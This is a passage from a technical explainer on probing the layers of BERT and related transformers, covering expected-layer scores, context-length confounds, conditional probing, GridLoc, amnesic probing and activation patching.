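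The expected layer also depends on the order in which layers are added, which is from the bottom up. Suppose that layer 0 alone scores 80, layers 0 and 1 score 88, layers 0 and 2 score 90, and all three score 91. Adding layer 1 first gives it 8 points and leaves 3 for layer 2, for an expected layer of 1.27. Adding layer 2 first gives it 10 points and leaves 1 for layer 1, for an expected layer of 1.91. Going from the bottom up makes sense because the network computes layer 1 before layer 2.

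### Why scores can rise at all

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing a message can't add information to it. BERT computes every layer from the sentence, so no layer can hold more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this in 2020 that probing is not meaningful, according to *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). But cumulative scores do rise, for two reasons.

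The first is that the probe reads only a few of the sentence's vectors. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the layer-0 vector for "toronto" holds information about that word and its position, but none about its neighbours. Layer 1 lets the vector draw on "smoked" and "playoffs". The sentence as a whole has gained no information, but the vector for "toronto" has. In symbols, if $X$ is the sentence, $Y$ the label and $I$ the mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), then

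$$I(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}; Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

holds for every layer, but $I(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}; Y)$ can be much larger than $I(\mathbf{h}_i^{(0)}; Y)$.

The second reason is that a layer can make information easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but a linear probe could find the topic only in the decrypted version. Similarly, BERT can rearrange information already in a vector so that a small probe can read it.

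A gain in the probe's score at layer 5 could mean that information arrived from another word, or that layer 5 made existing information more accessible. The expected layer does not distinguish between these cases.

Neither reason explains why a probe's score would fall when a layer is added. The probe can give the new layer almost no weight, so a drop must come from how the probe trained or generalised. Niu and colleagues describe such drops as common and large in the results of Tenney and colleagues. They argue that a probe's score depends on both the network's knowledge and the probe's ability to generalise, and that the two are hard to separate.

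### Context length can reverse the order of two tasks

If easy examples dominate the average, the expected layer should change when the examples do. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend tested this for one kind of difficulty, context length. They measure it as the distance from the first token of the earliest span to the last token of the latest one. This is the length of the name for an entity, and the length of the text spanning both mentions for coreference.

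They used BERT-base and all of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks except part-of-speech tagging. They trained the cumulative probes on each task's full dataset and split only the test examples by length. The expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose as they let longer examples into the test set. They then sorted the examples into ranges three tokens wide, such as 0 to 2 and 3 to 5, and computed an expected layer for each range. Three tokens was the narrowest width that kept at least 1% of the examples in each range.

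The expected layer for the whole dataset is a weighted average of the expected layers for the ranges. If range $g$ contains a share $p_g$ of the examples, its score rises by $G_g$ points in total, and its own expected layer is $E_g$, then

$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_g p_g\,G_g\,E_g}{\sum_g p_g\,G_g}$$

This is exact for accuracy and approximate for F1. In this made-up case with two ranges, short and long examples gain equally.

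| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of short examples | Expected layer, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 30% | 4.1 |
| Entities | 3 | 6 | 90% | 3.3 |

The expected layer for dependencies is one layer earlier than for entities among both short and long examples, but later overall, because most dependency examples are long and most entity examples are short. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

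Slobodkin and colleagues found that BERT-base can produce the same reversal. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in all four length ranges, but they would seem to come later if every entity example had a length of 3 to 5 and every dependency example a length of 9 or more. The same can happen with constituents and semantic roles. Roles came later in every range, but would come earlier if all the role examples were very short and all the constituents long. The second reversal is more damaging to the pipeline claim because grammar coming before roles is central to that claim.

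These cases are deliberately extreme, and no ordinary dataset looks like them. To see how much the order could vary, Slobodkin and colleagues worked out the lowest and highest expected layer that each task could have under any mix of lengths. Two tasks can swap places if these intervals overlap, as they do for proto-roles and relations. The seven tasks could appear in 196 different orders, including constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference, proto-roles.

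Varying the context lengths of the examples can produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks, or about 4%. Some of those 196 would need very unusual data, because the count lets each task have its own mix of lengths. The finding is still a serious problem for inferring the order of two nearby tasks from their expected layers.

### Two corrections for context length

Slobodkin and colleagues propose two ways to compare tasks fairly. The first is to impose one task's distribution of lengths on both. Statisticians call the remaining difference the natural direct effect (NDE), meaning the part of a difference that doesn't pass through an intermediate variable such as length:

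$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \left(E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\right) P(c \mid t_1)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the tasks and $c$ is a length range. In the made-up example, giving dependencies the same 90% share of short examples as entities lowers the expected layer for dependencies from 4.1 to 2.3. This is correctly one layer below entities.

The correction sometimes made a large difference to the gap between two tasks. One gap was close to zero before the correction and grew by 1.24 layers, more than fiftyfold. Another shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. In some pairs the order reversed. The formula weights each range only by its share of the examples, whereas the expected layer of a real dataset also depends on how much each range gains. The corrected gaps therefore won't exactly match those from a dataset rebuilt to have the chosen lengths.

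The other, simpler correction compares the tasks separately within each length range and doesn't combine the results. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend it for comparing several tasks on one mediating factor. They recommend the NDE when a researcher is examining several factors at once or has a realistic distribution of lengths to impose.

The tasks still differ after each correction. Dependencies still come before entities in every range of context length, so context length explains only part of the order. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original results and dispute only the conclusion that BERT works like the classical pipeline.

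How much their result weakens that conclusion depends on whether length is a nuisance or part of the task. A pronoun is often far from the name it refers to, which is one reason coreference is hard. If BERT resolves pronouns in higher layers because of this distance, it still resolves them late on ordinary text. But it would then also resolve a purely grammatical link between distant words late, and the explanation that the pipeline claim suggests, that BERT moves from grammar to meaning, would be wrong.

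Slobodkin and colleagues tested only one network. Each length range also has fewer examples than the full dataset, so its expected layer is noisier. The probes were trained on examples of all lengths together. If a task has few long examples, a late gain on them may partly reflect how few were in the probe's training data.

### Does "later" only mean "more spread out"?

Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the original figures. They numbered the eight tasks by their place in the pipeline and correlated this number with each measure. Pipeline order correlated weakly with the centre of gravity ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$) and very strongly with the expected layer ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$).

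The first result is weak evidence because, with only eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.84. Two of the eight tasks, proto-roles and relations, also have near-uniform mixing weights, which can't show where they belong in the order. The second result strongly supports the order that Tenney and colleagues reported, but Niu and colleagues argue that this order reflects something other than where each task is solved.

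Their main evidence is how the gains are distributed across layers. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. The tasks differ mainly in how far their smaller gains continue above the peak, whereas if BERT worked in stages, we'd expect the peak itself to move up the network from one task to the next. In BERT-large, a task with its whole gain in layer 1 has an expected layer of 1, and a task with equal gains in every layer has one of 12.5. Different amounts of spread could produce any value in between.

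Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from uniform across layers. This distance was also strongly correlated with the pipeline order ($r = -0.869$), so later tasks tended to have more uniform gains. They conclude that the data fit the pipeline no better than an alternative in which BERT handles surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel throughout its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

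They also object to averaging layer numbers because the numbers are ordinal, giving the order of the layers but not the distance between them. Suppose one task gets half its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 9, while another gets all of its gain at layer 4. Their expected layers are 5 and 4. But if layers 5 to 9 together did only as much processing as one lower layer, layer 9 would count as layer 5. The first task's average would then be 3, which is below the second task's 4.

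The objection doesn't affect every comparison. If one task has reached a smaller share of its total gain than another at every layer before the last, its expected layer is later however we space the layers. A researcher can check this by plotting both tasks' shares by layer. Niu and colleagues' correlations are open to the same objection, because numbering the tasks from 1 to 8 treats the steps between them as equal.

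As an alternative, they ranked each task's 24 gains by size and compared the ranking with layer order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1 based on how many pairs are in the same order on both lists. A high value means the gains shrink steadily with depth, so late tasks should have low values. The tasks are in pipeline order.

| Task | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
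| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

The values fall overall along the pipeline order ($r = -0.793$), which again agrees with Tenney and colleagues. But coreference, which should be one of the latest tasks, has a higher value than constituents. Much of the correlation comes from parts of speech and relations, the tasks at the two ends. Niu and colleagues read the ranks off unlabelled bar charts because the original paper doesn't give the gains as numbers, so small differences between tasks may not mean much.

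### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues also reanalysed the 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had found surface, syntactic and semantic features in that order from lower to higher layers. Jawahar and colleagues had trained a separate probe on each layer for two surface tasks (such as predicting a sentence's length), three syntactic tasks (such as detecting two swapped words) and five semantic tasks (such as predicting tense). Kendall's tau between each task's best layer and its level in the pipeline was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but 0.269 without the surface tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9.

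However, a reviewer pointed out that three of the five "semantic" tasks (tense, subject number and object number) are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If these tasks are really syntactic, we'd expect a weak separation between the two groups even if BERT did work in stages.

Their new probe, GridLoc, chooses which tokens and which layers to use separately for every sentence. For each layer it first computes weights over the tokens with a small recurrent network and averages the hidden states with them:

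$$a^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\mathbf{w}_{\text{token}}\cdot\text{RNN}(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_i a_i^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$$

It then combines these averages using the single-query attention over layers described earlier, which gives each sentence its own layer weights, and passes the result to a small classifier.

Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on BERT-base for the same ten tasks, with 20 random seeds and 30 epochs per seed. The layer with the largest weight correlated with the pipeline order (tau = 0.503). Without the surface tasks, the correlation fell to 0.134.

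The layer weights also varied across test sentences and random seeds. Across test sentences, the standard deviation of the top-weighted layer ranged from 0.6 layers for predicting parse tree depth to 2.4 for predicting tense. For detecting swapped words, it was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first seed's probe often put its largest weight on layer 12. In one run, the average weights took about 15 epochs to settle.

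Niu and colleagues treat this variation as evidence against explaining BERT by layer depth. But they froze BERT, so its hidden states were identical for every seed, and any difference between seeds must come from the probe. Noise in a measurement also lowers its correlation with other variables, so the correlation with pipeline order could be low even if that order exists. The correlation of 0.134 includes all 30 epochs of each run, even those before the weights had settled. It is also based on only eight tasks, regardless of the number of runs, and on the disputed labels.

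GridLoc's conclusions depend on attention weights being a good guide to importance. Niu and colleagues argue that attention doesn't overfit because training doesn't optimise it directly. This argument is weak because training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the same loss as the rest of the probe, so they can also fit accidents of the training data. Niu and colleagues also argue that attention has generally proved to be a good indicator of which features matter, but they acknowledge some controversy, and other researchers dispute the claim. GridLoc's layer weights also have the problems of ordinary mixing weights, such as being sensitive to vector length and shifting easily between similar layers.

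The token weights were much more stable. For most sentences, the probe gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and that token made linguistic sense for the task. It was the verb when predicting tense, and the conjunction when detecting coordinated sentences with swapped halves. Part of this consistency may come from the probe's design, which applies the same recurrent network to every layer. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so they should get similar token weights.

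The exception was tree depth, where the probe gave the most weight to different kinds of word at different layers. On average, prepositions had their largest weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues point out that these words appear at different depths even though parts of speech are a single stage of the pipeline. De Vries and colleagues likewise found that some parts of speech become predictable earlier than others. This evidence is more persuasive than the low correlations because two quite different methods agree, though neither shows that BERT uses the words in this order.

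### Conditional probing

Conditional probing addresses a different weakness. A probe's score for a layer also includes whatever the word alone would have predicted. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a hidden state that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "play". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on that hidden state would score worse than a probe on layer 0. The usual comparison, which subtracts layer 0's score from the layer's score, would suggest that the layer contributes nothing, even though it supplies the part-of-speech information that layer 0 lacks.

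Their method trains two probes. One reads the baseline $B$, usually layer 0, joined to the hidden state of the layer under study. The other reads the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their scores is what the layer adds:

$$\text{Score}([B;\, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}]) - \text{Score}([B;\, \mathbf{0}])$$

Suppose that a probe on layer 0 tags 90% of words correctly, a probe on layer 10 tags 88%, and a probe on both layers joined tags 97%. The usual comparison subtracts layer 0's accuracy from layer 10's, which gives layer 10 a score of −2. Conditional probing subtracts layer 0's accuracy from that of the joined layers, which gives layer 10 a score of 7.

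Hewitt and colleagues measure the difference in bits of usable information, or V-information, a theory that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains after seeing an input $R$ is the lowest average loss that any probe $f$ in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

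The information that a layer adds is the amount by which it lowers this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)})$$

If the family contained every possible function, this would be ordinary mutual information, and the encrypted and decrypted documents would score the same. With a restricted family, a layer can score higher by making information easier to use. In theory the result can't be negative, since a probe can always ignore the extra input.

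The table shows results for ELMo with linear probes, in bits.

| Property | Layer 1 minus layer 0 | Layer 2 minus layer 0 | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech (detailed) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
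| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 still has more information about grammar than layer 2, but its lead on parts of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or less. Much of layer 2's apparent weakness came from losing information about the word itself. In the sentiment row, layer 1's conditional score is 0.01 bits lower than the plain difference, which gives an idea of the noise. It should never be lower, because the joined probe can use everything the single-layer probe can.

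The effect was larger in RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Conditional probing showed that only the part-of-speech information already available at layer 0 decays in the later layers, while the information that needs context remains accessible much deeper into the network. The usual comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information decays overall. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it didn't change the results for entities or sentiment.

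In conditional probing, unlike cumulative scoring, a layer's score doesn't depend on the layers between it and the baseline. If layers 6 and 9 hold the same contextual information, conditional probing counts it for both, whereas cumulative scoring counts it only for layer 6. Conditional probing also doesn't reduce the results to an average layer. However, its probe has twice as many inputs, and the results still depend on the family of probes. It shows where information is available, which for parts of speech in RoBERTa is most of the network, so it doesn't identify a place where BERT or RoBERTa "solves" the task.

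### Measuring gains over the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, turned conditional probing back towards the question of where information first appears. They argue that in a pipeline built by people, we'd place the part-of-speech tagger at the point where it adds its tags, not at all the later points that still carry them. Their baseline is therefore the layer immediately below, and a layer's gain is

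$$\text{Accuracy}([\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)};\, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)}]) - \text{Accuracy}(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)})$$

Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero and divide each gain by the total, so that the layers' shares add up to one. Treating the drop at the top of the opening example this way would put its expected layer back at 1.73. Setting losses to zero adds its own bias, because random errors still count when they are positive, so layers that add nothing get a small share on average. Kunz and Kuhlmann limit this bias by averaging over ten random seeds.

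They tested two pairs of tasks, each with an expected order. The first pair compared words that have their most common part of speech, such as "play" as a verb, with words that don't. The second compared finding a word's parent in the parse tree with finding its grandparent. They used seven BERT models of the same size, each trained on a different language, and the table gives averages over all seven.

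| Task | Best layer, minus layer 0 | Best layer, conditional on layer 0 | Layer with the largest gain over the previous layer | Share of gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less common tag | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 61% |

Where a task appears to be solved depends on the measure. The layer with the most information is in the middle of the network, but most of the information appears in the first three layers. The largest gain came earlier for less common tags than for common ones, the opposite of what Kunz and Kuhlmann expected. Words with unusual tags need context most, and layer 1 is the first to supply any. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help most on these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

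Grandparents did come slightly later than parents when measured by the shares of the first layers. But no version of the measure gave consistent results across all seven models. Layer 1 supplied 47% of the gains for finding parents in the Czech model and none in the Hebrew and Turkish ones. An order found in one BERT may therefore not hold in another of the same design. Because the models differ in training data as well as language, this variation can't be traced to grammar.

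Kunz and Kuhlmann note that their measure ignores information that layers lose, and suggest running the same comparison from the top layer down. This would also show how much the results depend on the bottom-up order. In practice, conditioning on the previous layer gave nearly the same pattern as simply subtracting the previous layer's accuracy.

### Early layers and nearby words in newer models

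The early gains in all of these studies would make sense if the first layers mostly combine neighbouring words, which is enough to predict many labels. Some evidence for this comes from larger language models, where cutting a long prompt down to its last five tokens changes the final token's hidden state much less in the early layers than in the middle ones. That state changes slightly even at the first layer's output, so the early layers also use distant text.

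This does not show that the early layers specialise in nearby words. Each layer builds on the one below, so the effects of missing text accumulate, and hidden states would drift apart with depth even if every layer used distant tokens equally. Results also decline in the same layers whether prompts are cut to five tokens or ten, but if layers specialised by distance, the two declines should occur in different layers. A more direct test would measure how far back each layer's attention reaches.

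Probes on newer models also suggest that some properties have no single location. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1, for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes predicted inflection with 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every layer. A cumulative probe would attribute nearly all of this accuracy to the lowest layers, even though a probe on any single layer predicts inflection about as well.

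When linear probes predicted a word's dictionary form, their accuracy started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Non-linear probes lost less accuracy. The later layers therefore seem to keep much of a word's identity, but in a form that a linear probe can't read well. Conditional probing corrects for this loss by supplying layer 0 to the probe.

How researchers build the probe's input also matters. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which probes ten transformers for 58 psychological properties of words, warns that if a property's apparent location depends on how researchers extract a word's vector, conclusions about where models represent meaning may reflect the method rather than the model. It therefore compares three extraction methods, while most studies use one.

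Speech models raise a related difficulty, because they must first learn which stretches of sound count as units. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) reports probes for nine levels of linguistic structure, across layers and at successive points in training. Syntactic information consistently emerged last in training. But the final layers of one of the models still encoded lower-level units, which we wouldn't expect if processing followed a strict sequence of stages.

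## Does the model itself use the layers that a probe relies on?

A model often doesn't use the layers that a probe relies on, and the probe's mixing weights can't show whether it does. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes. Such experiments have found properties that probes read easily but the network doesn't rely on. They have also found that a property can be easiest to read in layers after the network has finished using it. In some networks, the layers where probes work best do match the layers the network uses, at least roughly.

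### Readable, read by the probe, or used by the model

The statement that a property "is in layer 9" can mean three different things:

- **Readable:** some probe trained on layer 9's hidden states can predict the property.
- **Read by the probe:** a particular probe draws on layer 9, so changing that layer's hidden states would change the probe's output.
- **Used by the model:** changing the property in layer 9's hidden states would change the model's own output.

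Single-layer probe scores are evidence that a property can be read from a layer. Mixing weights are imperfect evidence of which layers a particular probe relies on, because short vectors and near-duplicate layers distort the weights. Neither measures what the model itself uses, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick acknowledged.

A made-up language model with four layers has to continue "The boxes in the hall" with "are" rather than "is". The embedding of "boxes" marks it as plural. Layer 2 copies this mark to "hall", the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. No later layer attends to "boxes", but the residual connections still carry the mark upwards in its vector. The table shows what a probe on "boxes" would find, and what would happen if we replaced the hidden state of "boxes" with that of "box".

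| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single-layer probe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Does replacing the hidden state change the prediction? | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The probe's centre of gravity is 3.15, but the model stops using this vector by layer 2. Half the probe's weight is on layer 4, whose copy of the plural mark the model does not use. Only 0.05 is on layer 1, whose copy determines the prediction. Every layer carries the same mark, so training could have produced almost any weights.

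### Networks that store what they don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes properties that can't help with its task. They trained sentence encoders on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). For each of three properties, they built a control training set in which the property never varies. In the tense set, every sentence is in the past tense, so tense can't help predict the answer. They then probed for the property in the network trained on each control set and in one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent encoder that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

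| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varies | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy changed by less than a point in every row when the property was made useless for the task. Starting from random word vectors lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, so much of the information the probe used came from the pretrained vectors rather than the entailment task.

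A network trained only on past-tense sentences had no reason to discard tense either, but Ravichander and colleagues showed in a synthetic experiment that a probe can also detect a property that varies and is pure noise. Their network had to judge whether two strings begin with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" well above chance. Probe accuracy was lower for smaller encoders, which suggests that networks with spare room store more information they don't need. They tested only recurrent encoders and sums of word vectors, so transformers could behave differently.

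### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, approached the question from the other side. If BERT uses a property to predict words, deleting that property from the hidden states should make its predictions worse. They deleted it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes the part of every hidden state that lies along the classifier's direction $\mathbf{w}$:

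$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the hidden states, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats on what remains until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with 12 labels, each round can remove up to 12 directions.

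Any damage to a hidden state could hurt BERT's predictions, so the experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of directions as the original intervention, but chooses them at random. The second gives BERT the correct labels back and retrains its output layer, which should restore its accuracy if losing the label information caused the drop.

The table shows results for the top layer of BERT-base. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and got 94% right before any removal.

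| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right without the property | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
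| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can read from this layer but the model doesn't use. Probes found them with over 80% accuracy, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Removing the 12-tag part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy, and giving it the correct tags back restored that accuracy in full. The dependency result is weak evidence, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing the same number at random did almost as much damage.

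Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to word prediction ($p = 0.87$). That result depends on how the probes are scored. Always guessing the most common label gets 86% accuracy on entities but only 11% on dependencies. Subtracting this baseline from each probe's accuracy gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the drop in word prediction, based on their published numbers. Six properties are too few to establish whether the two are correlated.

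The importance of a property also varied between types of words. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the 12 tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

INLP is imprecise, which casts doubt on some of these results. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. They then tried mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average hidden state of all the other labels to the average for that label. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property while changing the hidden states as little as possible.

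Mean projection removed the detailed parts of speech by deleting 45 directions, where INLP had deleted 765. Word prediction accuracy was then 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after deleting 45 random directions. When mean projection removed the 12 tags, accuracy was 86.9%, a drop of about 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study. LEACE gave similar results. BERT therefore does use parts of speech to predict words, but much less than it appeared from the original results.

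### Removing a property one layer at a time

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from each layer in turn, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much more this hurt word prediction at the top than random removal did. They compared the result with the pipeline claim.

When BERT could see the word, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 41.0 points, although probes could read the tags at every layer with over 80% accuracy. Removing entities also did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 31.1 points. The entity result fits the pipeline order better, because parts of speech come first in that order. When the word was hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the top. Entities mattered most at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7.

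Elazar and colleagues argue that removal shows which layers process a property, whereas probes show only where it is easy to extract. Their data support a more modest conclusion, because BERT could identify a noun at layer 1 and carry that information to layer 11 before using it. Removing it at layer 11 would then hurt BERT's predictions even though that layer did not compute it. The pipeline claim is about when information appears, so it could be correct without showing when BERT uses that information.

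Removing a property also does less harm if later layers can rebuild it. With the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points after removal from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal from a higher layer. The peak at layer 11 may therefore be partly due to how few layers remained to rebuild the property.

The exact peaks are uncertain because the layer-by-layer experiments used INLP, removed varying numbers of directions, and ran on BERT-base, which is smaller than the BERT-large used for the main pipeline results. The difference between hidden and visible words is harder to dismiss, because a probe trained on visible words, as in edge probing, can't show which layers matter when BERT has to guess a hidden word.

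### Where probes and interventions agree

The best evidence that probe scores follow the model's processing comes from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), in which Mohebbi and colleagues studied grammatical agreement. In "The pictures of Martha [hidden word] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose "do" over "does", and the only clue is the plural "pictures". They used a method they call Value Zeroing to measure how much the hidden word's vector depends on each other word at each layer. The method recomputes the layer with one word's contribution to attention set to zero, then takes the cosine distance between the hidden word's new output vector and the original.

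They also probed each layer's vector for the hidden word to see whether it encoded singular or plural, using the description-length measure described earlier. Layers that drew more on the clue word tended to have better probe scores, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for the original BERT and 0.64 for a version fine-tuned on the task. In the fine-tuned version, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and those layers also drew more on the clue word.

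This shows that probe scores rise where the relevant information arrives, which is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than readability alone. But Value Zeroing measures the effect on a layer's own output, not on the final prediction. When Mohebbi and colleagues combined the Value Zeroing scores of all layers and compared them with the drop in BERT's confidence after blanking out each word, the correlation was a modest 0.26 to 0.31, though this was the highest of the methods they tested.

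Gradient methods, which estimate how sensitive the final prediction is to each word's vector at each layer, gave the opposite result. Their layer scores for the clue word had correlations of −0.77 to −1.00 with the probe scores. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that these methods are unreliable for single layers. The made-up "boxes" example suggests another explanation. The prediction depends on the vector for "pictures" only until BERT has copied its number to the hidden word, and the number becomes easier to read from the hidden word as BERT copies more of it. The gradient scores for "pictures" would then fall with depth as the probe scores for the hidden word rise.

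Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses a layer. The researcher replaces a hidden state with the one from another input, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes to match that input. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used both probing and patching on AION-1, a transformer for galaxy observations. Linear probes for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, explained 72% of the variance at the token embedding, 79% after the first layer's attention and 82% after the whole first layer. Patching confirmed that the first layer was the important one.

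Probing and patching agreed less closely in a study of writing style. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found that several language models gave shorter and less formal replies to prompts with hedges, tag questions and other features more common in women's writing. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe for these features did best at layer 5, and patching had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 7. The patching effects changed only gradually from layer to layer, so they identify the early part of the network but not layer 5 specifically.

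### Where they disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a real case much like the "boxes" example. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to 10 black shapes in an image. The network has one token for each patch of the image and reads the answer from an extra token called CLS. They probed the tokens for the count at each layer, and patched them between pairs of images with different counts.

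| Token | Where probes read the count with over 90% accuracy | Where patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A patch containing a shape | final layers | early and middle layers |
| CLS | middle layers onwards | final layers |

In the middle layers, patching a shape's token from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image already had the same shape in that position. The token therefore carried some information about the total that the network later used, but probes could barely decode it there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them did not change the answer. A scalar mix trained on these tokens would probably put most of its weight on the final layers, where the tokens no longer affect the answer.

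Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention gathers the count from the shapes' tokens in the middle layers and writes it to CLS, where the answer becomes stable only near the end. The result for the shapes' tokens in the final layers is partly due to the architecture, because the network answers from CLS alone and changes to the other tokens after the last layer can't affect the answer. The same is true of any token that a language model doesn't use for its prediction, so a probe on such a token can read information that can't affect the output.

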